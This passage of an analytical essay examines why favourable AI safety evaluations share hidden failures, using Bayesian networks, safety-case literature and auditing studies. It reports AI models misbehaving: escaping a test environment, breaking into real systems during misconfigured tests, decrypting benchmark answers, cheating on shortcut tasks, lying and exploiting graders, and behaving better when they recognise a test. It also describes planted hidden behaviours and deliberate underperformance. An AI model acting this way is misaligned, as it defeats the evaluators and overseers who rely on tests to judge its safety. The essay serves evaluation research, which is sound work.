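Competing companies can also depend on the same contractor. In the summer of 2026, misconfigured hacking tests that involved one vendor, Irregular, let models from three companies reach real systems. Anthropic was one of the three companies, and its incidents are described earlier.

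Some other incidents from that year, including UK AISI's hacking exercise with Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1's escape from its test environment, had different causes. Mythos 5.1 had to exploit a vulnerability to escape, whereas the misconfigured tests already had an open connection to the internet.

The three companies train their models separately and have no wish to help one another, but a problem with one supplier's tests affected all of them. Anyone who assumed their hacking tests were independent because the companies are independent would have missed this. Companies could help by naming in their system cards the contractor behind each outside test and the environments it reused.

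The case is evidence that evaluators can share a defect, but it is not an example of a false pass. Hacking tests are meant to find out whether a model can break into systems, and the same actions in a properly sealed environment might have counted as success. The open connection turned them into real intrusions and gave Anthropic a reason to make its risk rating less favourable. The case therefore does not show how often shared defects make faulty models look sound.

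An error that hid misbehavior would be harder to notice. Suppose a simulated computer silently blocked every attempt to delete a file. Every model tested on it would seem to leave the files alone, and no outside company would expose the error by finding an intruder in its systems. Evaluators could look for such errors by running the test on a model they know will misbehave.

They would have to repeat the check as models improve. When Anthropic audited the environments it uses to train models to operate computers, it found that around half of them rewarded some form of hacking or left an opening for it. Earlier models could not find these openings, and nobody had checked again with a stronger model.

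### Safety benchmarks that rank models differently

Many favourable reports consist of scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring them. One might expect two benchmarks for the same quality to rank models in roughly the same order. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested this with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. They grouped the safety benchmarks under seven concepts, such as bias and refusal, and calculated the rank correlation between each pair. This correlation is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order and averages about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

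Benchmarks for the same safety concept often produced only weakly correlated rankings. The concepts were broad, so some of these benchmarks may measure different things that are each worth measuring. Others may not measure what their names suggest. BBQ-accuracy is supposed to measure social bias, but its rankings resembled those of reasoning benchmarks more than those of other bias benchmarks. It is often the only bias benchmark that companies report when they release a model, so several companies' good results on bias may come from one benchmark that partly measures something else.

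Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks with the same task structure or scoring format sometimes agreed with each other more closely than benchmarks for the same concept did. The study left out multi-turn tasks, so its results may not apply to audits like Petri's.

Benchmarks with unrelated rankings do not necessarily provide independent evidence. The table shows invented scores for five models on two safety benchmarks with a pass mark of 90.

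| Model | First benchmark | Second benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| A | 98 | 97 |
| B | 97 | 94 |
| C | 96 | 96 |
| D | 95 | 98 |
| E | 94 | 95 |

The rank correlation between the two benchmarks is zero. But suppose that all five models are faulty and pass both benchmarks only because they recognise them as tests, and that the small differences in score come from unrelated details, such as how well each model follows the required format. Then both benchmarks wrongly pass all five models, even though their rankings are uncorrelated.

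A rank correlation describes how scores vary from one model to another, while conditional independence concerns whether a faulty model that has passed one test is more likely to pass the next. High rank correlations can be harmless if they come from real differences between sound and faulty models.

If two benchmarks measure different things, a model that passes both has passed a broader test. But each fault may be detectable by only one of the benchmarks, so the second result does not corroborate the first.

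### When the model recognises the test

Evaluators who share no software, contractor or benchmark still face the same model, and it may recognise all their tests.

Recognizing a test can affect a model's results on ability as well as conduct. BrowseComp is a benchmark that asks models to find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. Leaked answers in papers and blog posts are a familiar problem because any model with web access may find them, but in these cases the model went looking for the answers. Anyone else who ran the benchmark with similar access could have obtained the same inflated score.

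In tests of conduct, Anthropic distinguishes cues in the environment, such as an implausible user or inconsistent tool results, from cues in the task itself, such as unusual authority or access to secrets. Better scenario-writing can remove the first kind, but the test often needs the second, because a model cannot show whether it would abuse secret information unless it has some. Evaluators who have never met may therefore give a model the same kind of cue if they are testing for the same fault.

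To reduce the avoidable cues, Petri 2.0's developers rewrote the seeds and added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's messages and sends it back for revision if it seems unrealistic. The new seeds alone reduced recognition in Claude models by a median of 21.7%, the classifier alone by 37.2%, and both together by 47.3%. These figures count only cases where the model stated in its reasoning that it was being tested. Anthropic expected unstated recognition to fall too, but had no concrete evidence of how much. According to the Meridian Labs documentation, the realism filter is off by default in the current version.

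The rewriting also lowered the rate of drastic, unrequested actions for several models. When the developers read the transcripts, they found that temptations now came later and amid more routine material, and that some models had missed them. A model that never notices an opportunity to misbehave gets the same good score as one that notices and declines. Anthropic explains that a later add-on called Dish makes tests more realistic by using the instructions and surrounding software of real deployments.

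Recognition seems to be increasing among recent Claude models. On the measure described earlier, it rose from 32% of audit transcripts for Opus 5 in July to 36% for Opus 5.5 in September and 43% for Mythos 5.2 in November. cheema finds even these figures hard to interpret because the card is confusingly worded and does not disclose all the results.

The most direct evidence on behaviour is still peralice's experiment with one added line about a benchmark. peralice also ran Fable 5.2 on a wider set of tasks with tempting shortcuts. It cheated in about 10% of runs on average, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best model, and nearly all the cheating came from two environments. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task that happened to have an exploitable flaw, and it seemed to peralice to lie, overclaim and exploit weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5. One ordinary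 task is thin evidence, but if that impression is right, much of the threefold difference reflects how easily Fable 5.2 could tell planted shortcuts from real ones.

To correct a test result for recognition, a reader needs to know both how often it happens and what it does. If a model misbehaves at rate u when it does not recognise the test and at rate v when it does, and it recognises a proportion a of its tests, an evaluator will observe the rate

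a × v + (1 − a) × u.

Suppose u is 34% and v is 7%, Fable 5.2's cheating rates without and with peralice's added line, and a is 43%. The observed rate is then 22%, about two thirds of the rate in situations the model takes to be real. This is only an illustration, because the three numbers come from different tests and even from different measures of recognition. If v were equal to u, a would have no effect on the observed rate. cheema calls this property evaluation invariance, and points out that under Anthropic's guidelines, Claude may notice a test but should behave the same way regardless.

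Comparing the transcripts where a model recognised the test with those where it did not would not give reliable values for u and v. A blatant temptation may be both easier to recognise and harder to resist, so the two groups would contain different kinds of scenario. Changing only one line, as peralice did, avoids this problem, though being told about a test may affect a model differently from working it out.

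Recognising a test could also make a model look worse than it is. A model that thinks nothing around it is real may take risks it would avoid elsewhere, and the Claude models that broke into real companies' systems had been told they were in a simulation. The worrying case for a reader of favourable reports is that v is lower than u, and a developer can find out only by measuring both.

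## What several favourable reports show, and what another would add

Four evaluators report that the same AI model behaves well. The model may have recognised the tests, and two of the evaluators used the same tool. Recognition can affect all four reports, but a fault in the tool can affect only two. A Bayesian network can represent both failures, whereas the earlier formula allows for only one shared failure. The numbers below are illustrative and assume that sound models always pass.

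### Four reports in one network

Call the evaluators A, B, C and D, and suppose that A and B share the tool. In the network, arrows run from the model's true state and from test recognition to all four reports, and from the tool's blind spot to reports A and B only.

A faulty model recognises the tests and behaves well in all four with probability 0.15. If it does not, the tool cannot detect its fault with probability 0.2, in which case A and B both pass it. Each evaluator unaffected by either failure wrongly passes the model with probability 0.3, independently of the others.

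Take first a faulty model that does not recognise the tests. A and B both pass it with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3² = 0.272, and C and D both pass it with probability 0.3² = 0.09. All four therefore pass it with probability 0.272 × 0.09 ≈ 0.0245. Including recognition, the probability that a faulty model gets four favourable reports is

0.15 + 0.85 × 0.0245 ≈ 0.171.

A sound model gets them with probability 1, so the likelihood ratio is 1/0.171, or about 5.9.

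A reader might instead know each evaluator's overall false-pass rate and treat the reports as independent. The rate is 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.44 = 0.524 for A and B, and 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.3 = 0.405 for C and D. Multiplying the four rates gives 0.045, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 22. Starting from even odds, this reader would reach 96%, whereas the network gives 85%. A sceptic who starts at 5% should reach 24%, but would reach 54% by assuming independence.

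If a faulty model has passed all four tests, there is an 88% chance that it recognised them, a 9% chance that the tool's blind spot hid the fault, and a 3% chance that four separate mistakes did.

### What a fifth report would add

If sound models always pass, another favourable report divides the odds that the model is sound by the probability that a faulty model that passed every earlier test would also pass this one. The table applies this to three possible fifth reports.

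| Fifth report | Odds multiplied by | Ratio of all five reports | Probability of a sound model, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same tool as A and B, recognisable test | 1.02 | 6.0 | 86% |
| Different tool, recognisable test | 1.09 | 6.4 | 86% |
| Exposed to neither shared failure | 3.3 | 19.5 | 95% |

The third report has the same false-pass rate, 0.3, as the others when nothing shared goes wrong. Changing the tool alone achieves little, because a faulty model that has passed the four tests has probably recognised them. Monitoring real use might provide a report of the third kind, since there is no test to recognise. But its independence is also an assumption. If a model able to recognise the four tests has a one-in-five chance of also evading the fifth check, the factor falls from 3.3 to 2.4.

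The next table shows how the ratio for the original four reports, 5.9, changes when one input changes and the others stay the same.

| Input | Set to zero | Halved | Doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test recognition (0.15) | 41 | 10.2 | 3.2 |
| Blind spot in the shared tool (0.2) | 6.4 | 6.1 | 5.4 |
| Each evaluator's own false passes (0.3) | 6.7 | 6.5 | 3.3 |

Reducing test recognition raises the ratio far more than reducing either of the other inputs. Even if evaluators made no mistakes of their own, the ratio would rise only to 6.7. With no recognition it would be 41, and the tool's blind spot would then become important, because removing it as well would triple the ratio to 123.

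A model that recognises the tests may still fail some of them. If it has a 10% chance of failing each one, the ratio for four favourable reports rises to 8.4.

### Ten papers that share an assumption

The same problem arises when AI systems do the safety research. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at UK AISI (2026) consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps establish whether the next is safe. They ask how such a programme could estimate the probability that the next agent is scheming, that is, covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective.

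Suppose an agent writes ten papers, each with evidence that its successor is not scheming. If the papers are independent, scheming looks very unlikely. But all ten might depend on the same assumption about how AI agents behave. Readers who do not allow for this will be overconfident, even if each paper reports its own results and uncertainty correctly.

In an invented example, each paper doubles the odds against scheming, so ten independent papers would multiply them by 1,024. But if there is a one-in-ten chance that their shared theory is wrong in a way that would make all ten reassuring about a scheming agent, together they can multiply the odds by at most 10.

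Bowkis and colleagues identify three sources of correlated uncertainty. The agents that do the research share weights, architectures, training data and training pressures. The people who review it share biases. The research process also relies on shared assumptions, methods and concepts. Some of the resulting links are easy to spot, such as when two papers use the same technique for reading a model's internal states, but others will be unknown.

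Groups of papers can be dependent even when no pair is correlated, as with the three jurors described earlier, so checking the papers two at a time can miss this. The dependence can also change suddenly. If the next agent learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that had ruled this out fails at once, and correlations measured on earlier agents would not have predicted it. Relying on a few key papers makes the dependence simpler, but the reader must then trust whoever chose them.

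The argument shows that such errors are possible, but not how common they are. They also occur in human research, but Bowkis and colleagues expect automated research to be worse, partly because copies of one agent are more alike than human researchers are, and partly because the copies can produce far more papers. Using agents from several developers might help, though the measurements on AI judges suggest it would not help much.

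Their paper suggests borrowing methods from forecasting and safety engineering. In particular, it points to Bloomfield and Rushby's proposal in *Assurance 2.0* (2020) to use Bayesian networks when several items of evidence for one claim are not independent.

### Dependence in safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers sometimes support one claim with two separate arguments, called legs. The safety case for the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain used two legs to support a claim about the software in its main protection system.

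Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004) explain in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* why one line of argument may not be enough. Suppose 4,603 tests without a failure would give 99% confidence that a system fails less than once per thousand demands, provided the tests resemble real use. If the engineers are only 99% sure of that resemblance, and cautiously treat the claim as false without it, their doubt rises from 1% to about 2%. More tests of the same kind cannot bring it below 1%.

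A second leg might be a mathematical proof that the program matches its specification. The proof doesn't help if the specification is wrong, nor do the tests if the engineers misjudge which outputs are correct. A misunderstanding of what the system is supposed to do could cause both errors. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) models such a case as a Bayesian network. In one calculation, the specification is wrong with probability 0.2 and the proof is infallible. If the engineers judge the tests correctly whenever the specification is wrong, the remaining doubt is 0.00022. If they always misjudge them in those cases, it is 0.098, about 450 times as much.

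In a less extreme example, each leg alone leaves a doubt of 0.12 and the two together leave 0.045. The second leg removes nearly two thirds of the doubt, but the remaining doubt is still about three times the 0.014 that comes from multiplying the legs' separate doubts.

Littlewood and Wright also found a case in which 17,921 tests without a failure reduced confidence in the system from 99.6% to 67%, because the probability that the engineers were misjudging the outputs rose from 0.6% to 47%. They found this example by numerical search and take no position on whether real experts would hold beliefs that lead to it.

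Dependence does less harm, and can even help, when several claims must all be true. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined part of a safety case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. If its seven components were independent, they needed 99.3% confidence in each to be 95% confident in the conclusion. If all the doubts came from a single source, so that the seven were true or false together, confidence in the conclusion would be 99.3%. A map of dependence therefore has to distinguish separate arguments for one claim from steps that must all hold.

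### Swapping parts and planting faults

A network shows which causes the reports share, but not how often those causes fail. One way to find out is to swap parts between evaluators. Suppose A passes a model and C finds a fault. If C's grader scores A's transcripts and finds the fault, A's grader missed it. If C's grader finds nothing either, A's scenarios probably never drew the fault out. When every combination of scenarios and graders passes the model, swapping doesn't show whether the model is sound or every combination missed a fault.

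Models with known faults remove that ambiguity. Suppose two evaluators test 100 such models and each passes 30, including 20 that both pass. If their errors were independent, we would expect both to pass only 9. A faulty model that has passed the first test passes the second with probability 20/30, so the second favourable report multiplies the odds that a model is sound by 1.5. A reader who didn't know how many faulty models both evaluators had passed would have used 1/0.3, or 3.3.

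The number of models needed is large but feasible. To move a reader from even odds to 95% confidence that a model is sound, a set of favourable reports must be 19 times as likely for a sound model as for a faulty one. A faulty model must therefore get all of them no more than once in 19 times. If evaluators tested 56 unrelated faulty models and none got a full set of passes, they could rule out a higher rate at the conventional 95% confidence level.

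*AuditBench* is the largest public collection of planted faults described here, with 56 models. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained each model to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and to deny it when asked. They installed each behaviour in four ways, so the models have much in common. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools and finished each investigation with up to ten guesses about the hidden behaviour.

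How a model was trained affected how well nearly every tool worked. Across tools, the investigator succeeded 51% of the time on the easiest type of model and 22% on the hardest. On the hardest type, nine of the twelve added tools did worse than just chatting with the model. If real faults vary in this way, evaluators with different tools will tend to fail on the same models.

Planted faults may not resemble natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training can leave traces that make a fault easier to find. Their investigator also knew there was something to look for, which a real auditor does not. None of the 14 behaviours consists of acting well whenever the model recognises a test, so evaluators cannot use the collection to estimate the most important number in the four-report network. They would need models trained to behave that way.

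Human audits of planted faults are harder to repeat. In a 2025 exercise described by Sheshadri and colleagues, three of four teams found a model's hidden objective. Because the exercise used only one model, it can't show how often the teams' failures would coincide. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) used ten models, some of which deliberately underperformed on tests, but only one team of auditors. The exercise could not be repeated once that team knew the answers and, according to its report, can't be used to estimate detection rates. It was more useful for showing how particular methods fail.

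### Methods that fail on different faults

Evaluators can also try to make their errors less alike. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended Eckhardt and Lee's model of separately written programs to programs written by deliberately different methods. They found that such programs could in theory fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

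The same mathematics applies to methods of finding faults. For a given fault, let a be the probability that the first method misses it and b the probability that the second does. If the methods err independently on any one fault, then across all faults both miss at the rate

E[ab] = E[a] × E[b] + Cov(a, b).

The first term is the rate under independence. Using one method twice replaces the covariance with the variance of a, which is never negative. With two different methods, the covariance is negative if faults that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Fewer faults then get past both methods than if the methods were independent.

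In *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) admit that this is unlikely for separately written programs but think it more plausible for fault-finding. They used an experiment with two railway signalling programs, each containing eight planted faults. Of the students whose results they kept, 27 looked for the faults by reading the code and 36 by running tests. In the second program, 15% of the readers and 94% of the testers missed one fault, while 81% of the readers and 28% of the testers missed another.

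| Faults missed by both of two attempts | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the code twice | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Testing twice | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One of each, if independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |
| One of each | 19.9% | 17.9% |

The combination had a lower joint miss rate than independence would give only in the second program, where the covariance was negative. But in both programs its rate was lower than that of either method used twice. Littlewood and colleagues prove that this is always so if the methods differ and two applications of one would be as effective as two of the other. They calculated the joint miss rates from the separate ones, assuming that a reader and a tester err independently on any particular fault.

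Two of the behaviours in AuditBench follow a similar pattern. The investigator missed a model's habit of deferring to mistaken users in 47 of 64 runs when it could only chat with the model, and in 23 of 64 when it could also read transcripts from Petri. When a model withheld information to protect animals, the investigator missed the behaviour in 4 runs without Petri and 27 with Petri. If runs are independent for a given behaviour, two investigations without Petri would both miss it 27% of the time, averaged over the two behaviours. One investigation with Petri and one without would both miss it 15% of the time. Multiplying the average miss rates, which assumes that misses are independent overall, gives 16% for either pair. Sheshadri and colleagues chose these behaviours to illustrate the contrast, so the average over all 14 would probably be less favourable to using one investigation of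 each kind.

Tools that look different can still miss the same problem. Some AuditBench models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. None of the tools that read or altered the models' internal states helped the investigator find this. A tool that made the model write the user's next message helped in 29 of 32 runs on two versions of the model, because the invented users kept claiming to work at Anthropic.

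In the four-report network, the best fifth test would be one that catches faulty models that pass the other tests by recognising them. Suppose it passes only 10% of the faulty models that recognise the other tests, but 50% of the other faulty models. Its overall false-pass rate is 44%, worse than the earlier fifth report's 30%. Yet after four favourable reports, a pass on this test multiplies the odds by 6.7, twice as much as the earlier fifth report does.

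### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Most proposals on auditor independence concern money and control. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for auditors to disclose financial ties to developers, and for people to wait before moving between the industry and auditing, in either direction. It also calls for standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and for ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes one way to do this, a common fund that the leading developers would pay into.

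Shopping for auditors can greatly weaken the evidence even when the auditors are independent. Suppose eight auditors each pass a faulty model with probability 0.3, and the developer hires all eight and publishes just four favourable reports whenever it gets four or more. A faulty model would get at least four 19% of the time, so the likelihood ratio for the published reports is about 5. If the developer had hired only four auditors and all four had reported favourably, the ratio would be 123.

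Rules about money do not deal with every common cause. If an auditor has no financial tie to the developer but uses the same tool on tests that the model can recognise, the auditor's favourable report still multiplies the odds by only 1.02. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, lists "robust methodological independence" among the possible benefits of outside assessment, but outside assessors can provide it only if they use different methods.

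It would help if auditors defined their own measures instead of confirming ones the company has selected, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. They also want audits to follow a standard process, automated where possible, which has the same benefits and risks as a shared tool. They recommend that findings state their assumptions and lapse when these no longer hold, which would be useful when a new ability in the model undermines many results at once.

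Readers also need to know what the auditors have in common. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from ISED, the Canadian government's department for innovation and industry, recommends that evaluators disclose enough for others to judge an evaluation's limits and, where feasible, repeat it. The same details would let a reader draw the arrows in a network showing how the evaluations are related.

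### Are the probabilities only guesses?

The ratio of 5.9 depends heavily on the value of 0.15 assumed for test recognition, which nobody has measured. With the same four reports, a developer who assumed 0.01 would get a ratio of 29, and a critic who assumed 0.5 would get 2. This is a serious objection to publishing 5.9 as if it were a measurement.

Having to guess the probability of recognition is not a reason to leave shared failures out, because a reader who multiplies the reports' ratios as if they were independent is also guessing. Treating the four reports as independent gave a ratio of 22, which is what the network gives if the probability of recognition is about 0.02 and the other inputs stay the same. That is an optimistic guess. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) think it inevitable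 that expert judgement will continue to play an important part in such cases.

Bloomfield and Rushby do not generally recommend putting numbers on these probabilities, but they find it enlightening to try a range of values and see what changes. A reader can also work backwards from a final figure to the belief it requires, which is easier to argue about than the figure itself. To go from even odds to 95%, someone who accepts the other inputs must believe that the probability of recognition is below 0.03.

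Someone who cannot choose between two values can use both. A value of 0.05 gives a ratio of 13.7, and 0.25 gives 3.7. If the two values seem equally likely, averaging the two probabilities that a faulty model passes all four tests gives the correct ratio, which is again 5.9. Averaging the ratios themselves would give 8.7, which is too high.

For any guess at the probability of recognition between 0.05 and 0.25, a fifth report from the same tool multiplies the odds by between 1.01 and 1.06, while one exposed to neither shared failure multiplies them by 3.3. An evaluator can therefore use this comparison to decide what to do next without knowing the true probability.

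Larger networks are harder to defend. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (2026) describes a method that requires the user to supply three kinds of parameter at every step of an argument. Barrett and colleagues found it difficult to quantify confidence even in their small fragment, although they concluded that trying to do so can improve a safety case.

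One of those three parameters, called leakage, covers uncertainty that the listed causes do not explain. The four-report network omits it, so using that network means assuming that recognition and the tool's blind spot are the only shared failures. If there were a 0.02 probability that some cause nobody has thought of would make a faulty model pass every test, the four reports and the best fifth report in the first table would have a ratio of 14 instead of 19.5. No number of further reports exposed to that cause could raise the ratio above 50.
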